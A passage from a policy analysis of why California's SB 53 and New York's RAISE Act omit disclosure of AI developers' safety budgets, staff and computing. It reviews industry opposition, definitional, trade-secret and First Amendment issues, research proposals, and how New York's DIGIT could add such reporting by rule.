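Companies might reply that published details tend to become obligations. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made this argument about safety techniques in a letter quoted by the committee, saying that a developer should not be "beholden" to a method in its protocol when a better one is available. Companies could have a similar worry about resources. If a developer finds a way to run the same tests with half the computing power, the share it uses for safety falls and it may look careless. But this is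 mainly a problem for promises about future spending, since a company that reports last year's figure can briefly explain the drop.

### Industry pressure

Opponents of SB 1047 had already shown how hard they would fight a stricter law. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, warned in March that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". Y Combinator, a venture capital firm, criticized the burden on developers in a letter signed by more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Newsom, called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

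The state's business lobby was harsher. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition told legislators that no amount of adjustment could fix the bill, and noted that many of its members had signed voluntary commitments with the White House. The Chamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) criticized the bill's liability risks, its rules on identifying customers and its shutdown requirements. In a letter published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, eight other organizations, including NetChoice and TechFreedom, argued that some of the bill's mandates went beyond the European Union's AI Act.

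These complaints were not about safety budgets, which SB 1047 would not have required developers to disclose. But the sponsors of SB 53 had just lost a bill to this opposition, so they may have avoided unfamiliar demands the second time, though none of them is on record as saying so.

In 2025 the opponents began objecting to disclosure itself. Chamber of Progress told the committee that SB 53 required an impractical amount of documentation and that publishing so much detail would erode a developer's competitive edge. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition called the required disclosures "far too specific" and compared publishing a developer's security practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online.

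The coalition got much of what it wanted:

| What the coalition asked for in July 2025 | What the signed law does |
|---|---|
| Less detail in the main safety document | Requires only how the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Use of existing model cards, with a high-level summary of evaluations and any third-party involvement | Accepts model cards and requires summaries |
| Contractors kept out of the definition of "employee", though a separate term could cover them as whistleblowers | Goes further and gives contractors no whistleblower protection |
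| A penalty for false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith |
| No unchecked power for the Attorney General to redefine which developers are covered | Has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature |
| Redaction of "other confidential or proprietary information" | Does not add this ground |
| 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty | Gives no such period |
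| A focus on the model's risk instead of the developer's size | Keeps a revenue test, at a higher level |

Legislators replaced the July requirement that transparency reports disclose the time and extent of outside evaluators' access with a requirement to summarize the evaluators' involvement, in wording close to the coalition's. Of the provisions legislators are known to have dropped, the July requirement came closest to requiring a resource figure.

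In September the coalition thanked legislators for reducing the level of detail but still opposed the bill unless they amended it further, according to the committee. Such pressure explains cuts to a bill well, but it can explain why a requirement was never proposed only if the sponsors anticipated the opposition.

The reporting burden is not a very persuasive argument against requiring resource figures in particular. Large developers already keep payroll and computing records, and adding up safety spending, headcount and compute once a year should take less work than writing and updating a framework on ten subjects. Concern for startups is a good reason to exempt them, as both states did from the heavier duties.

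### New York's alignment with California

New York's legislature passed a bill that did not require resource figures in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished, so it could not have originally copied the omission from California. Alignment with California can at most explain why the governor and legislature did not add the requirement when they rewrote the law.

In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. The June bill set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, preferred a national standard but called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right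 direction".

Hochul said she wanted a common benchmark for the two states, which made a new kind of disclosure less attractive but did not prevent one. New York still departed from California where it had a reason to, by requiring registration, charging a fee and setting a shorter deadline for incident reports. It could easily have added resource figures to its disclosure statement, which has no equivalent in California, without changing the ten subjects the two laws share.

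Andrews reports that Bores, the sponsor in the Assembly, said the law laid a foundation for "greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action in years to come". So he did not regard the list of disclosures as complete.

### What would count as safety spending

Safety work is hard to define, which would have been a better reason for the omission than most of those above, but it is not among the stated reasons. Legislators had trouble defining other terms. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained to the committee that SB 53 used three overlapping terms for dangers and incidents, and the legislature later merged "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". A legal definition of safety spending would surely have produced a similar argument.

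Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on research, security and content moderation together. Its safety share depends on how many of these activities it counts. (The figures are invented.)

| Activity | Annual cost | Safety share if this and every activity above it count |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, on making models pursue the goals their developers intend | $50 million | 1% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | $75 million | 2.5% |
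| Security, including protection of model weights | $200 million | 6.5% |
| Content moderation | $175 million | 10% |
| Tuning models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $750 million | 25% |

The same company can truthfully report 1% or 25%, depending on what it counts. The narrow count doesn't suit these laws because it leaves out tests for dangerous abilities and the protection of model weights, both of which the frameworks must cover. The broad count includes much work that the company would do anyway to sell its product. Content moderation is also a poor fit, since much of it deals with spam, harassment and other harms far short of catastrophe.

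Tuning causes the largest difference, and its cost is hard to divide because tuning also improves the product. The company could defend any of three methods. It could count the whole $750 million. If a fifth of the training examples concern harmful requests, it could count a fifth of the cost, or $150 million, which would bring the total share down to 13%. Or it could count only the extra cost of including those examples, which might be much lower.

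The percentage also depends on which costs the company includes in the total. If it counts security and moderation as safety spending but leaves them out of the total, it divides $1.25 billion by $4.625 billion and gets 27%.

A single percentage, with no definition of safety spending, would therefore be nearly useless for comparing companies, and might favor those that count the most activities as safety. A law could avoid much of this problem by requiring a separate figure for each activity, as in the table, so that readers could choose which ones to add up. Developers might still disagree about which engineers belong under security, but they could no longer use a large tuning budget to hide a small testing budget. Public companies already report their spending on research and development, although that category also has unclear boundaries.

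Even well-defined figures would not measure safety, and a developer could improve its figures by hiring people who contribute little. In a related argument about which companies SB 53 should cover, the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition told the committee that a developer's size and resources are a poor guide to the risk from its models.

The coalition was right that the connection is loose, but legislators kept the revenue test, presumably because an imperfect measure was good enough for deciding which companies deserved attention. Resource figures could be used in the same way, though neither a low figure nor a high one would be enough to judge whether a company is safe.

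### Trade secrets

Companies are reasonably concerned that disclosing some of these numbers would reveal trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Competitors could use a detailed breakdown of computing power by project to infer which research a company considers promising. They would learn much less from the total number of people who test models for dangerous abilities.

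The trade groups wanted more protection than they got. According to the committee, they argued in September that requiring sensitive information but letting developers redact it and justify the redactions was worse than not requiring it at all. In an earlier letter quoted in the July analysis, Chamber of Progress objected that even describing what a company had redacted could expose its business strategy.

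The best reply to the trade-secret objection is that both laws already let developers make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets. That right would have automatically applied to a clause on safety resources in the framework or the transparency report.

This reply works better as a legal defence than as a promise of transparency, because companies could redact the figures the public wanted. The word "necessary" gives the Attorney General some basis to challenge excessive redactions. A company would struggle to show, for example, that a competitor could profit from a year-old, rounded staff total.

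The Constitution also limits mandatory disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data a pesticide maker had submitted to the federal government, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government may therefore have to pay compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A company that submits data knowing that the law allows disclosure has a much weaker claim, so a statute is easier to defend if it announces its requirements in advance.

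A court can strike down a disclosure law even if companies had advance notice. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have allowed the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A safety budget seems less sensitive than a recipe, since a competitor cannot copy a product from it, but a full account of how a company uses its compute might be closer to a recipe.

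### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly a court reviews a disclosure requirement depends largely on the kind of statement it compels. The California experts had this in mind when they advised that courts are more likely to uphold requirements to disclose plain facts.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Under it, a state may require a company to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to say that clients who lost might still owe costs.

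Courts refused to apply that lenient test in two later cases. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court did not apply it to a California rule that made pregnancy clinics post a notice about state services, including abortion, because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and the subject was controversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California sided with the social media company X against a law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought these reports went beyond commercial speech and forced companies to take positions on disputed questions, so it applied a much stricter test.

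A developer could cite *X Corp.* to challenge a requirement to disclose its safety budget, headcount or compute. If the law left "safety" undefined, the developer would have to decide whether making a chatbot politer counts as preventing a catastrophe, and its answer would be an opinion on a disputed question. The developer could also argue that the lenient test should not apply even to plain facts, because an annual report to the state is not an advertisement.

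The state's best answer would be to define precisely what companies must disclose. For example, it could ask how many full-time employees tested a company's models for the ability to help make biological weapons. The company would then report a fact about its own business, without having to say whether the number is adequate or whether the danger is serious. A court might still apply the stricter test, and the state would then have to show that it had a compelling reason and that no less intrusive rule would work.

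A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. xAI challenged that law on trade-secret and free-speech grounds, and in March 2026 a federal trial judge declined to suspend it while the case continued. The ruling gives the states some encouragement, but it doesn't settle whether they could require developers to disclose safety budgets, because it is preliminary, comes from one trial judge and concerns only training-data documentation.

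The First Amendment probably does not explain why the laws leave out safety budgets, headcount and compute. Both states require frameworks in which developers judge which dangers are serious, where to set thresholds and what protection is adequate. Such frameworks look more like the reports in *X Corp.* than a staff count does, so a legislature worried mainly about compelled speech would probably have asked for more numbers and fewer explanations.

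## Proposals to make developers report safety resources

Some researchers want AI developers to spend a minimum share of their budgets or computing power on safety. Others want developers to report figures on research staff and computing, mainly to track the automation of AI research. The most specific reporting proposal, from March 2026, would give outsiders a count of safety researchers almost as a by-product.

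These are all requests or recommendations. Several bills in Congress would make developers disclose more about safety, but the provisions described below do not set a minimum for safety resources or require developers to report them.

### Calls for a minimum share

The best-known proposed figure comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), who called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. In their article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, they estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and argued that developers could not solve the open problems simply by training bigger models. They also worried that a developer that waited for better safety methods would fall behind less careful competitors.

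This request to spend did not include a duty to report. In a separate passage, Bengio and colleagues listed what governments should require, including incident reports, registration of key information about models and their data, and monitoring of supercomputer use. The list did not include safety budgets, so a company could have agreed to the request without giving outsiders any way to check whether it had complied.

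Their definition of the work was broad enough to include reducing bias, making models reliable in unfamiliar situations and building defences against AI-enabled attacks, so a third is easier to reach than it would be for catastrophic risk alone. The invented developer in the previous section, which could truthfully report a safety share of anywhere from 1% to 25%, would still have missed the target whichever figure it reported.

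In July 2024 five US senators wrote to OpenAI and asked, among other things, whether it would honour its pledge to dedicate 20% of its computing power to AI safety research. They did not propose a rule for the industry.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed that regulation set a minimum share of computing power for safety research. *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes its ideas as tentative, would have each developer use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise once the arrangement seemed to be producing useful work.

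The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to distinguish safety research from capability research, because most projects involve both. It proposes making developers publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share, with limited exceptions. Auditors with employee-level access would check whether the company had published the work. A company that used the safety share to improve its products would pay for all of the work, and its competitors could use the published results.

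A company may keep its best code out of experiments that it must publish, and the research may then reveal less about the models it actually uses. The AI Futures Project proposes letting auditors approve redactions case by case, but says it is unsure which design is best.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked where extra computing for safety should come from. Gan modelled a developer that starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Taking computing from customers immediately reduces the service they receive, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the end of that research, when its computing would become available for other uses.

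In the main scenario, capability research is the cheaper source whenever it takes more than 64% of total computing, regardless of how much customers could use. Gan compared this threshold with the accounts in Anthropic's registration statement, a document that a company files before selling shares to the public. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. Everything else therefore accounted for at least 62% in 2025, just below the threshold, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, above it. But this remainder includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could still be below 64%.

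Anthropic has told investors more about how it divides its computing than California's or New York's AI safety laws require it to tell anyone. Those accounts still do not show what share goes to safety.

Gan also tested how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before it knows how well safety research works. The loss was small unless safety work also made models more capable. In the worst case in one version of the model, fixing the shares in advance added 5.9 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Knowing about this overlap beforehand eliminated that increase, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive did not reduce it. These figures rest on assumed risks, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and are not forecasts. They suggest that a regulator should ask which safety projects also improve products, as well as how large the safety budget is.

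### Metrics for staff, computing and money

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed fourteen metrics, three of which measure resources, for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Most of the team worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. They wanted to know whether safety research was keeping pace with capability research and whether people could still supervise the AI systems.

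| Metric | What a company would count | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Proposed for confidential reporting to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head count and performance | Researchers, by team and seniority, and how their performance varies | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | No |
| Distribution of computing | Operations used for each activity, from early training to serving customers | Moderate to high | High | Yes |
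| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research and development spending | High | Moderate | Yes |

Only the head count would directly produce a safety figure, because Chan and colleagues want it broken down by team. The computing metric is broken down by stage of work, with no separate category for safety. The nearest category, evaluation, would combine tests for dangerous abilities with ordinary performance tests.

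The capital share does not separate safety from other research either. A company that spends $3 billion of a $4 billion research budget on computing has a capital share of 75%, whether its safety team is large or small.

For the head-count metric, Chan and colleagues suggest salaries and computing budgets as possible signs of how researchers' performance varies. If a company also broke those down by team, a reader could roughly estimate the people, money and computing power behind its safety work. Chan and colleagues do not propose this use, and they warn that sharing salaries could cause public criticism and awkwardness among employees.

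They recommend that companies start tracking all three metrics and that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly limited to industry-wide totals. They name computing and the capital share as promising candidates for this reporting, but not head counts, which they suggest non-profit researchers estimate from public sources such as LinkedIn.

### Resource figures in the transparency plans

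General plans for AI transparency have mostly used resource figures to decide which companies to cover. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggested covering developers with annual revenue of about $100 million, or with research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* sets duties concerning a safety framework, a system card and a statement that the developer has complied, but it does not require developers to publish their revenue or spending.

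A policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about SB 1047 wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They proposed that developers disclose major new capabilities when they first observe them, the goals and principles they train models to follow, and their reasons for believing that their models will not cause a catastrophe. They also proposed whistleblower protection. They chose not to ask how a company had achieved a capability, since the answer could expose proprietary details, and they did not ask for any figures on resources.

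*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments receive information about the computing and other resources used in training. Its list of risk-management information covers security standards, staff screening, audits and internal reviews, but not the safety team's size or budget. The proposal is more useful on who should see each item. Commercially sensitive information about building a model would go only to governments, while information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that share their own.

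In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) went further with *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law. The law would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would report every quarter on the automation of their research in four categories, one of which is safety, evaluation and oversight, and would have four business days to report a material change.

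Each filing would include the share of computing used for autonomous work in each category and the share of AI output that a person had reviewed. ARI bases the filing schedule on the reports public companies file with securities regulators. It argues that governments should start collecting these figures early because human oversight of AI research weakens as automation grows.

ARI's computing figure could easily stay the same when a developer cuts safety work. Suppose a developer uses 50 units of computing for safety, and AI systems do 30 units of that work without supervision, so the autonomous share is 60%. If the company cuts its safety computing to 5 units the next quarter, and 3 of those are autonomous, the share is still 60%. If the company instead divided the autonomous safety work by all its research computing, and that total didn't change, the figure would fall by nine-tenths. The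 blueprint's wording seems to allow either method, and ARI leaves the measurement rules to the regulator.

| Plan | Resource tests for coverage | Resource figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues, April 2024 | None proposed | Computing and other resources for training, to governments only |
| Foundation for American Innovation, October 2024 | None proposed | None |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Revenue, computing, and research or capital spending | None |
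| ARI, August 2026 | Training computation and training expenditure | Share of computing used for autonomous work in each category |

ARI would keep the filings confidential but require public summaries for the category that includes safety. It considers this information less commercially sensitive than the rest and more useful to the public. This argument helps advocates of disclosing safety resources because it comes from a plan that otherwise accepts companies' need for secrecy.

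The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published a longer list of 23 recommendations in the same month. One would encourage developers to move computing power and staff away from the riskiest automated research once that research crossed a danger threshold. Developers could put those resources into safety or into applying existing models more widely, so the proposal would not set a minimum level of resources for safety. IFP also recommends that companies publicly share trends in their automated research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* defends such sharing as a return to earlier practice, when OpenAI published details of how it had built GPT-3.

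### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposal of 2026 is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports closely follow the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft would also require independent safety audits. Like the audit requirement in SB 1047, this would not in itself require developers to report the size of their safety teams.

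One part of the draft does concern staff, requiring companies to report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs. The table of contents in *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, lists a section on disclosures under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, the federal law on advance notice of layoffs. That law generally defines a mass layoff as one affecting at least 50 people at a single site, so a developer that replaced 20 safety testers with AI would probably not have to report it under this provision.

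Obernolte and Trahan later introduced a bill based on one part of the draft. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the bill's main requirements as independent audits and transparency reports for large developers.

Other bills would give the federal government different information:

- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give it access to frontier models for testing, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.
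- A House Republican's bill would require reports of serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches, as described in PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).
- The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act had gone to a House committee by April 2026. AlgeriaTech's *The Bill That Tests Washington's AI Patience* (2026) presents it as a transparency-only bill, and says that earlier bills on reporting computing power had stalled.

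None of these provisions would require developers to spend on safety or report safety resources. These are only the main provisions, though, and a bill could contain a smaller reporting requirement or let an agency add one. State legislatures may also have considered such a duty in bills that attracted little attention. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would use developers' spending only to determine which developers it covers.

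### A head count by team, worked through

Chan and colleagues' proposed head count is the closest thing to a ready-made disclosure of safety resources. They define who counts but omit several details a law would need, so the version below borrows from the other plans.

The ratio would divide the number of researchers on safety teams by the number of all AI researchers at the company. Chan and colleagues exclude people who build products on top of existing models, as well as business, marketing and legal staff, so a lawyer who helps write the company's safety framework would not count. Chan and colleagues do not ask for a single safety total, which means readers would choose which teams to add up.

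They set no reporting period, but ARI's quarterly schedule would suit this item. The company should report the average count for the quarter, because a count taken only on the last day could include people lent to the safety team for a week.

Gan's results are another reason for short reporting periods. In one version of his model, devoting a constant 14.8% of computing to safety left a 57.7% chance of catastrophe. Devoting 25.8% early and 5% later left a 52.1% chance and cost customers the same. An annual average could make those two plans look much alike, and it could hide similar changes in safety staffing.

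Someone would also have to confirm that the figures are accurate. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may find company figures hard to verify, and suggest that independent organizations corroborate or collect them. Anthropic's framework requires each company to name an officer responsible for compliance, who could sign the figures. ARI's rules would penalize a company for knowingly reporting a false figure and protect one that corrected an honest mistake.

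Industry-wide totals would hide the companies that matter most. If four developers each had a safety share of 2% and a fifth of the same size had 12%, the average would be 4%, and readers couldn't tell which company had raised it. Publishing each company's figures, as ARI would do with its safety summaries, would avoid this.

A filing might look like this, with two lines on computing added for comparison. (The numbers are invented.)

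| Item | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 40 | 35 |
| Researchers testing for dangerous abilities | 30 | 28 |
| Researchers monitoring AI systems used inside the company | 10 | 7 |
| All AI researchers | 1,000 | 700 |
| Safety share of researchers | 8% | 10% |
| Computing used by the three safety teams | 8 units | 12 units |
| All research computing | 100 units | 300 units |
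| Safety share of research computing | 8% | 4% |

The best argument for reporting the head count is that it shows how many people are available to check AI systems' work. Suppose that in the first quarter AI systems produce 2,000 pieces of work a week that need review. Ten monitors, each working 40 hours a week, would have 12 minutes for each piece. If the systems produce 8,400 pieces a week by the fourth quarter and there are seven monitors working the same hours, they would have 2 minutes for each.

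A company would also have difficulty arguing that the totals are valuable secrets, because outsiders can already estimate some head counts from LinkedIn.

Automation is also the main problem for this proposal. If AI systems do more of the research, headcount becomes a worse measure of how much safety work gets done. The company in the table lost ten safety researchers but used 50% more computing for safety, and might have completed more experiments. Safety researchers still became a larger share of its staff because it cut other teams faster. A reader who saw only the staff figures could overestimate or underestimate the company's safety work.

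Chan and colleagues partly answer this by recommending that their metrics be read together, and they note that a smaller staff can weaken oversight even if research speeds up. In the example, the computing lines show that safety received more computing while its share of research computing halved, and the staff lines show that fewer people supervised the work.

But this answer makes the proposal somewhat less appealing. The computing figures are the ones that Chan and colleagues consider highly sensitive, and a company would have to label each computing job by team as well as by stage to report safety computing separately. The head count alone would be easier to adopt now, while people still do much of the work. A law that relied on it for long would probably have to add computing, perhaps with the staff figures made public and the computing figures reported to the government in confidence.

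## How the two states could add resource figures under existing law

New York's regulators could probably require developers to disclose some figures on their safety resources without new legislation. California's regulators could not, because SB 53 gives no agency a general power to add to what developers must disclose. New York would have to rely on two short passages of the RAISE Act, and a developer could reasonably challenge its reading of both.

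### Section 1428 and the registration form

The first passage, section 1428(2) in the New York State Legislature's final text, lets DIGIT prescribe the form of the disclosure statement, which must "contain all the information required by the office". The next subdivision lists specific items, mainly names, addresses, owners and contacts.

DIGIT could argue that the quoted words would have no effect if it could ask only for the listed items, and courts generally avoid reading a statute in a way that leaves part of it without effect. It may also need more than those items to do its job, since it cannot charge developers in proportion to their size without knowing how big they are.

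A developer could answer that the phrase appears in a sentence about form and manner, so it covers practical details such as signatures and proof that the person filing is authorized to act for the company. Section 1428 deals with who a developer is and what it owes the state, and a count of safety testers has little to do with either. A company also needs a current statement to operate a frontier model in New York, so if the phrase had no limits, DIGIT could make permission to operate depend on any fact it chose. A court might hesitate to allow that.

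The developer's reading seems somewhat stronger for safety figures, and DIGIT's for figures it needs to calculate the fee, such as a company's total computing power.

Including a safety figure in the disclosure statement would also affect when companies have to file, because a material change in the reported information requires an early renewal. A company that registered with 80 safety staff and six months later had 40 would probably have to file again. DIGIT would need to define a material change, perhaps as a rise or fall of more than a fifth, so that companies would know when to renew early.

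### Section 1429 and additional reporting

Section 1429, the more promising of the two, authorizes DIGIT to adopt regulations that implement the act. If DIGIT determines that doing so would facilitate safety and transparency, it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements". The section's three examples are information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frontier AI frameworks to DIGIT.

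Resource figures could be included because the examples follow the words "including but not limited to", which leave the list open. The legislature also found that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the risks. It is hard to judge whether a developer's care is proportionate without knowing how much effort the developer makes.

Developers can argue that DIGIT may only "consider" new requirements, which is weaker than a power to impose them. This is not very convincing, since the section is headed "Rulemaking authority" and considering a requirement would achieve little if DIGIT could never adopt it. Developers can also argue that all three examples concern incidents or safety plans. Courts often limit a general phrase to things that resemble the examples beside it, and a safety budget doesn't much resemble these.

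In a third reply, developers could argue from the law's history that New York meant to stay close to California's law except where it clearly departed from it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the governor first proposed replacing the whole bill with the exact wording of California's law, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. Developers could also cite the governor's objection, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, to broad obligations that lacked specificity. But California has no equivalent of section 1429, so the section is itself a clear departure. And a staff count with a written definition would be more specific than most of what the law already requires.

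New York's highest court has limited what an agency can do under a broad grant of power. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted on its own. Under the test that grew out of the case, courts consider whether the agency made policy trade-offs that belong to the legislature, whether it created rules without legislative guidance, whether the legislature had tried and failed to pass a law on the issue, and whether the agency used its own expertise.

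A resource rule would do reasonably well on this test. DIGIT would be adding to an existing disclosure system under a section that mentions additional reporting. New York has no known series of failed bills on safety resources, and a financial regulator knows how to define and check company figures. The rule would be weakest on policy trade-offs if DIGIT tried to decide how much of a model's training cost counts as safety.

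The chances therefore depend on the figure:

- **Staff involved in an incident.** After a critical safety incident, DIGIT could ask how many people had been monitoring the model and how many responded. This is close to the first example in section 1429 and seems the safest request, but most reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened.
- **Staff who test or monitor models.** A regular count is further from the examples but has a clear link to safety, because it helps readers judge the tests in a transparency report.
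- **Computing power used for tests.** The link to safety is just as clear. Companies would object more strongly on commercial grounds, and DIGIT would have to define which computing jobs count.
- **The whole safety budget.** This has the weakest legal footing, because DIGIT would have to settle which costs belong to safety before the number meant anything.

### How DIGIT would make the rule

DIGIT could add an optional question to its portal almost immediately, since the state's Administrative Procedure Act does not treat explanatory forms with no legal effect as rules. A compulsory question would probably count as a rule and have to go through the usual steps:

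1. DIGIT drafts the text and a regulatory impact statement, which covers its legal authority, the need for the rule, the expected costs and paperwork, and the alternatives it considered.
2. The state publishes a notice of the proposal in the State Register, its weekly bulletin of agency rules.
3. The public has at least 60 days to comment.
4. If DIGIT makes substantial changes, it publishes a revised proposal and takes comments for another 45 days.
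5. DIGIT responds to the comments, files the final rule and publishes a notice of adoption.

To require a figure under section 1429, DIGIT would also have to determine that the new requirement facilitates safety and transparency. DIGIT would be wise to put its reasons in writing, because a company that sued would probably challenge them first.

If DIGIT published a proposal at the start of April 2027, the first comment period would end around the beginning of June. If it then revised the proposal once in August, adopted it in the autumn and gave companies time to prepare, the first figures might arrive in early 2028. This schedule may be optimistic because the office is still hiring.

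Enforcement would depend partly on where DIGIT put the figure. A company that fails to correct false information in a disclosure statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Attorney General's larger penalties apply to documents required "under this article", and the state would argue that this includes documents required by a regulation adopted under the article. It would be safer for DIGIT to say so in the rule.

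### Who could read the figure

The RAISE Act's exemptions from New York's public records law, the Freedom of Information Law, do not mention disclosure statements, so the act would give no special protection to a resource figure in one.

The records law has its own exception for trade secrets and for business information whose release would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company that supplied it. A developer can ask for this protection when it files. If someone later requests the document, the agency must let the developer argue against release, and if the dispute goes to court, the developer must prove that the exception applies.

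DIGIT would in effect choose the readers when it chose the document:

| Where the figure might go | Provision | How often | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Section 1428(2) | Every two years, or after a material change | DIGIT, and anyone whose records request succeeds |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Section 1429 | Normally every three months | DIGIT, and any agency it passes the summary to |
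| Separate report to DIGIT | Section 1429 | As the rule provides | DIGIT, and anyone whose records request succeeds |
| Notice on the developer's website | Section 1429 | As the rule provides | Everyone |

The act lets developers redact trade secrets from documents they publish to comply with section 1421, which covers frameworks and transparency reports. That right would not clearly cover a separate notice required under section 1429, so DIGIT would have to decide whether to include a similar right in its rule.

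DIGIT could also collect the figures in confidence and publish only totals in its annual report.

### What New York plans to do next

State officials have said they want to build on the RAISE Act, though their reported ideas have mostly concerned safeguards and testing. In September 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Hochul had suggested the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Section 1429 covers only reporting and publication, so the state would need a new law to make developers build such a switch, but it might not need one to make them report whether a model has one.

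When Hochul launched the state's research centre in November, she also planned to explore more ways to strengthen AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre is at Binghamton University and has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act: OpenAI, Anthropic must register*.

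The centre's reviews of companies' frameworks with DIGIT could produce better evidence for a resource rule. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies make public, so its reviewers could see that a framework promises thorough testing but couldn't check whether the company has the staff to do it. If they reported this problem for several companies, DIGIT would have a good reason to determine that staffing figures would facilitate transparency.

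Attorney General James's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit could also recommend a rule requiring resource figures. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) lists developing policy proposals among the unit's tasks. The unit cannot write the rule itself because the RAISE Act gives that power to DIGIT.

The unit may also learn about staffing from employees. In September the Attorney General urged workers to report "dangerous and potentially illegal activity" at companies that develop AI, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Some reports may describe overworked safety teams. A pattern of such complaints would help justify a reporting rule, even if no single complaint revealed a violation.

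DIGIT's annual reports, which begin in 2028, will go to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of two legislative committees. If DIGIT doubted its power to demand resource figures, it could use a report to recommend that the legislature grant that power clearly. Legislators could act sooner, for example by adding an item to the proposed RAISE Act 2.0.

### Why California would need a new law

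SB 53 gives four state bodies something to report or recommend:

| Body | Subject | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Critical safety incidents, anonymized and combined | Every year from 2027 |
| Attorney General | Whistleblower reports, anonymized and combined | Every year from 2027 |
| Department of Technology | Whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer | Every year from 2027 |
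| Government Operations Agency | A plan for the CalCompute cluster | By 1 January 2027, if the legislature funds the work |

None of these duties covers the contents of frameworks or transparency reports. The Department of Technology comes closest, because it must consider which developers have enough resources to count as large. It might conclude that spending on computing is a better test than revenue, but it could only recommend that change to the legislature, and the test would measure a company's total resources rather than its safety spending.

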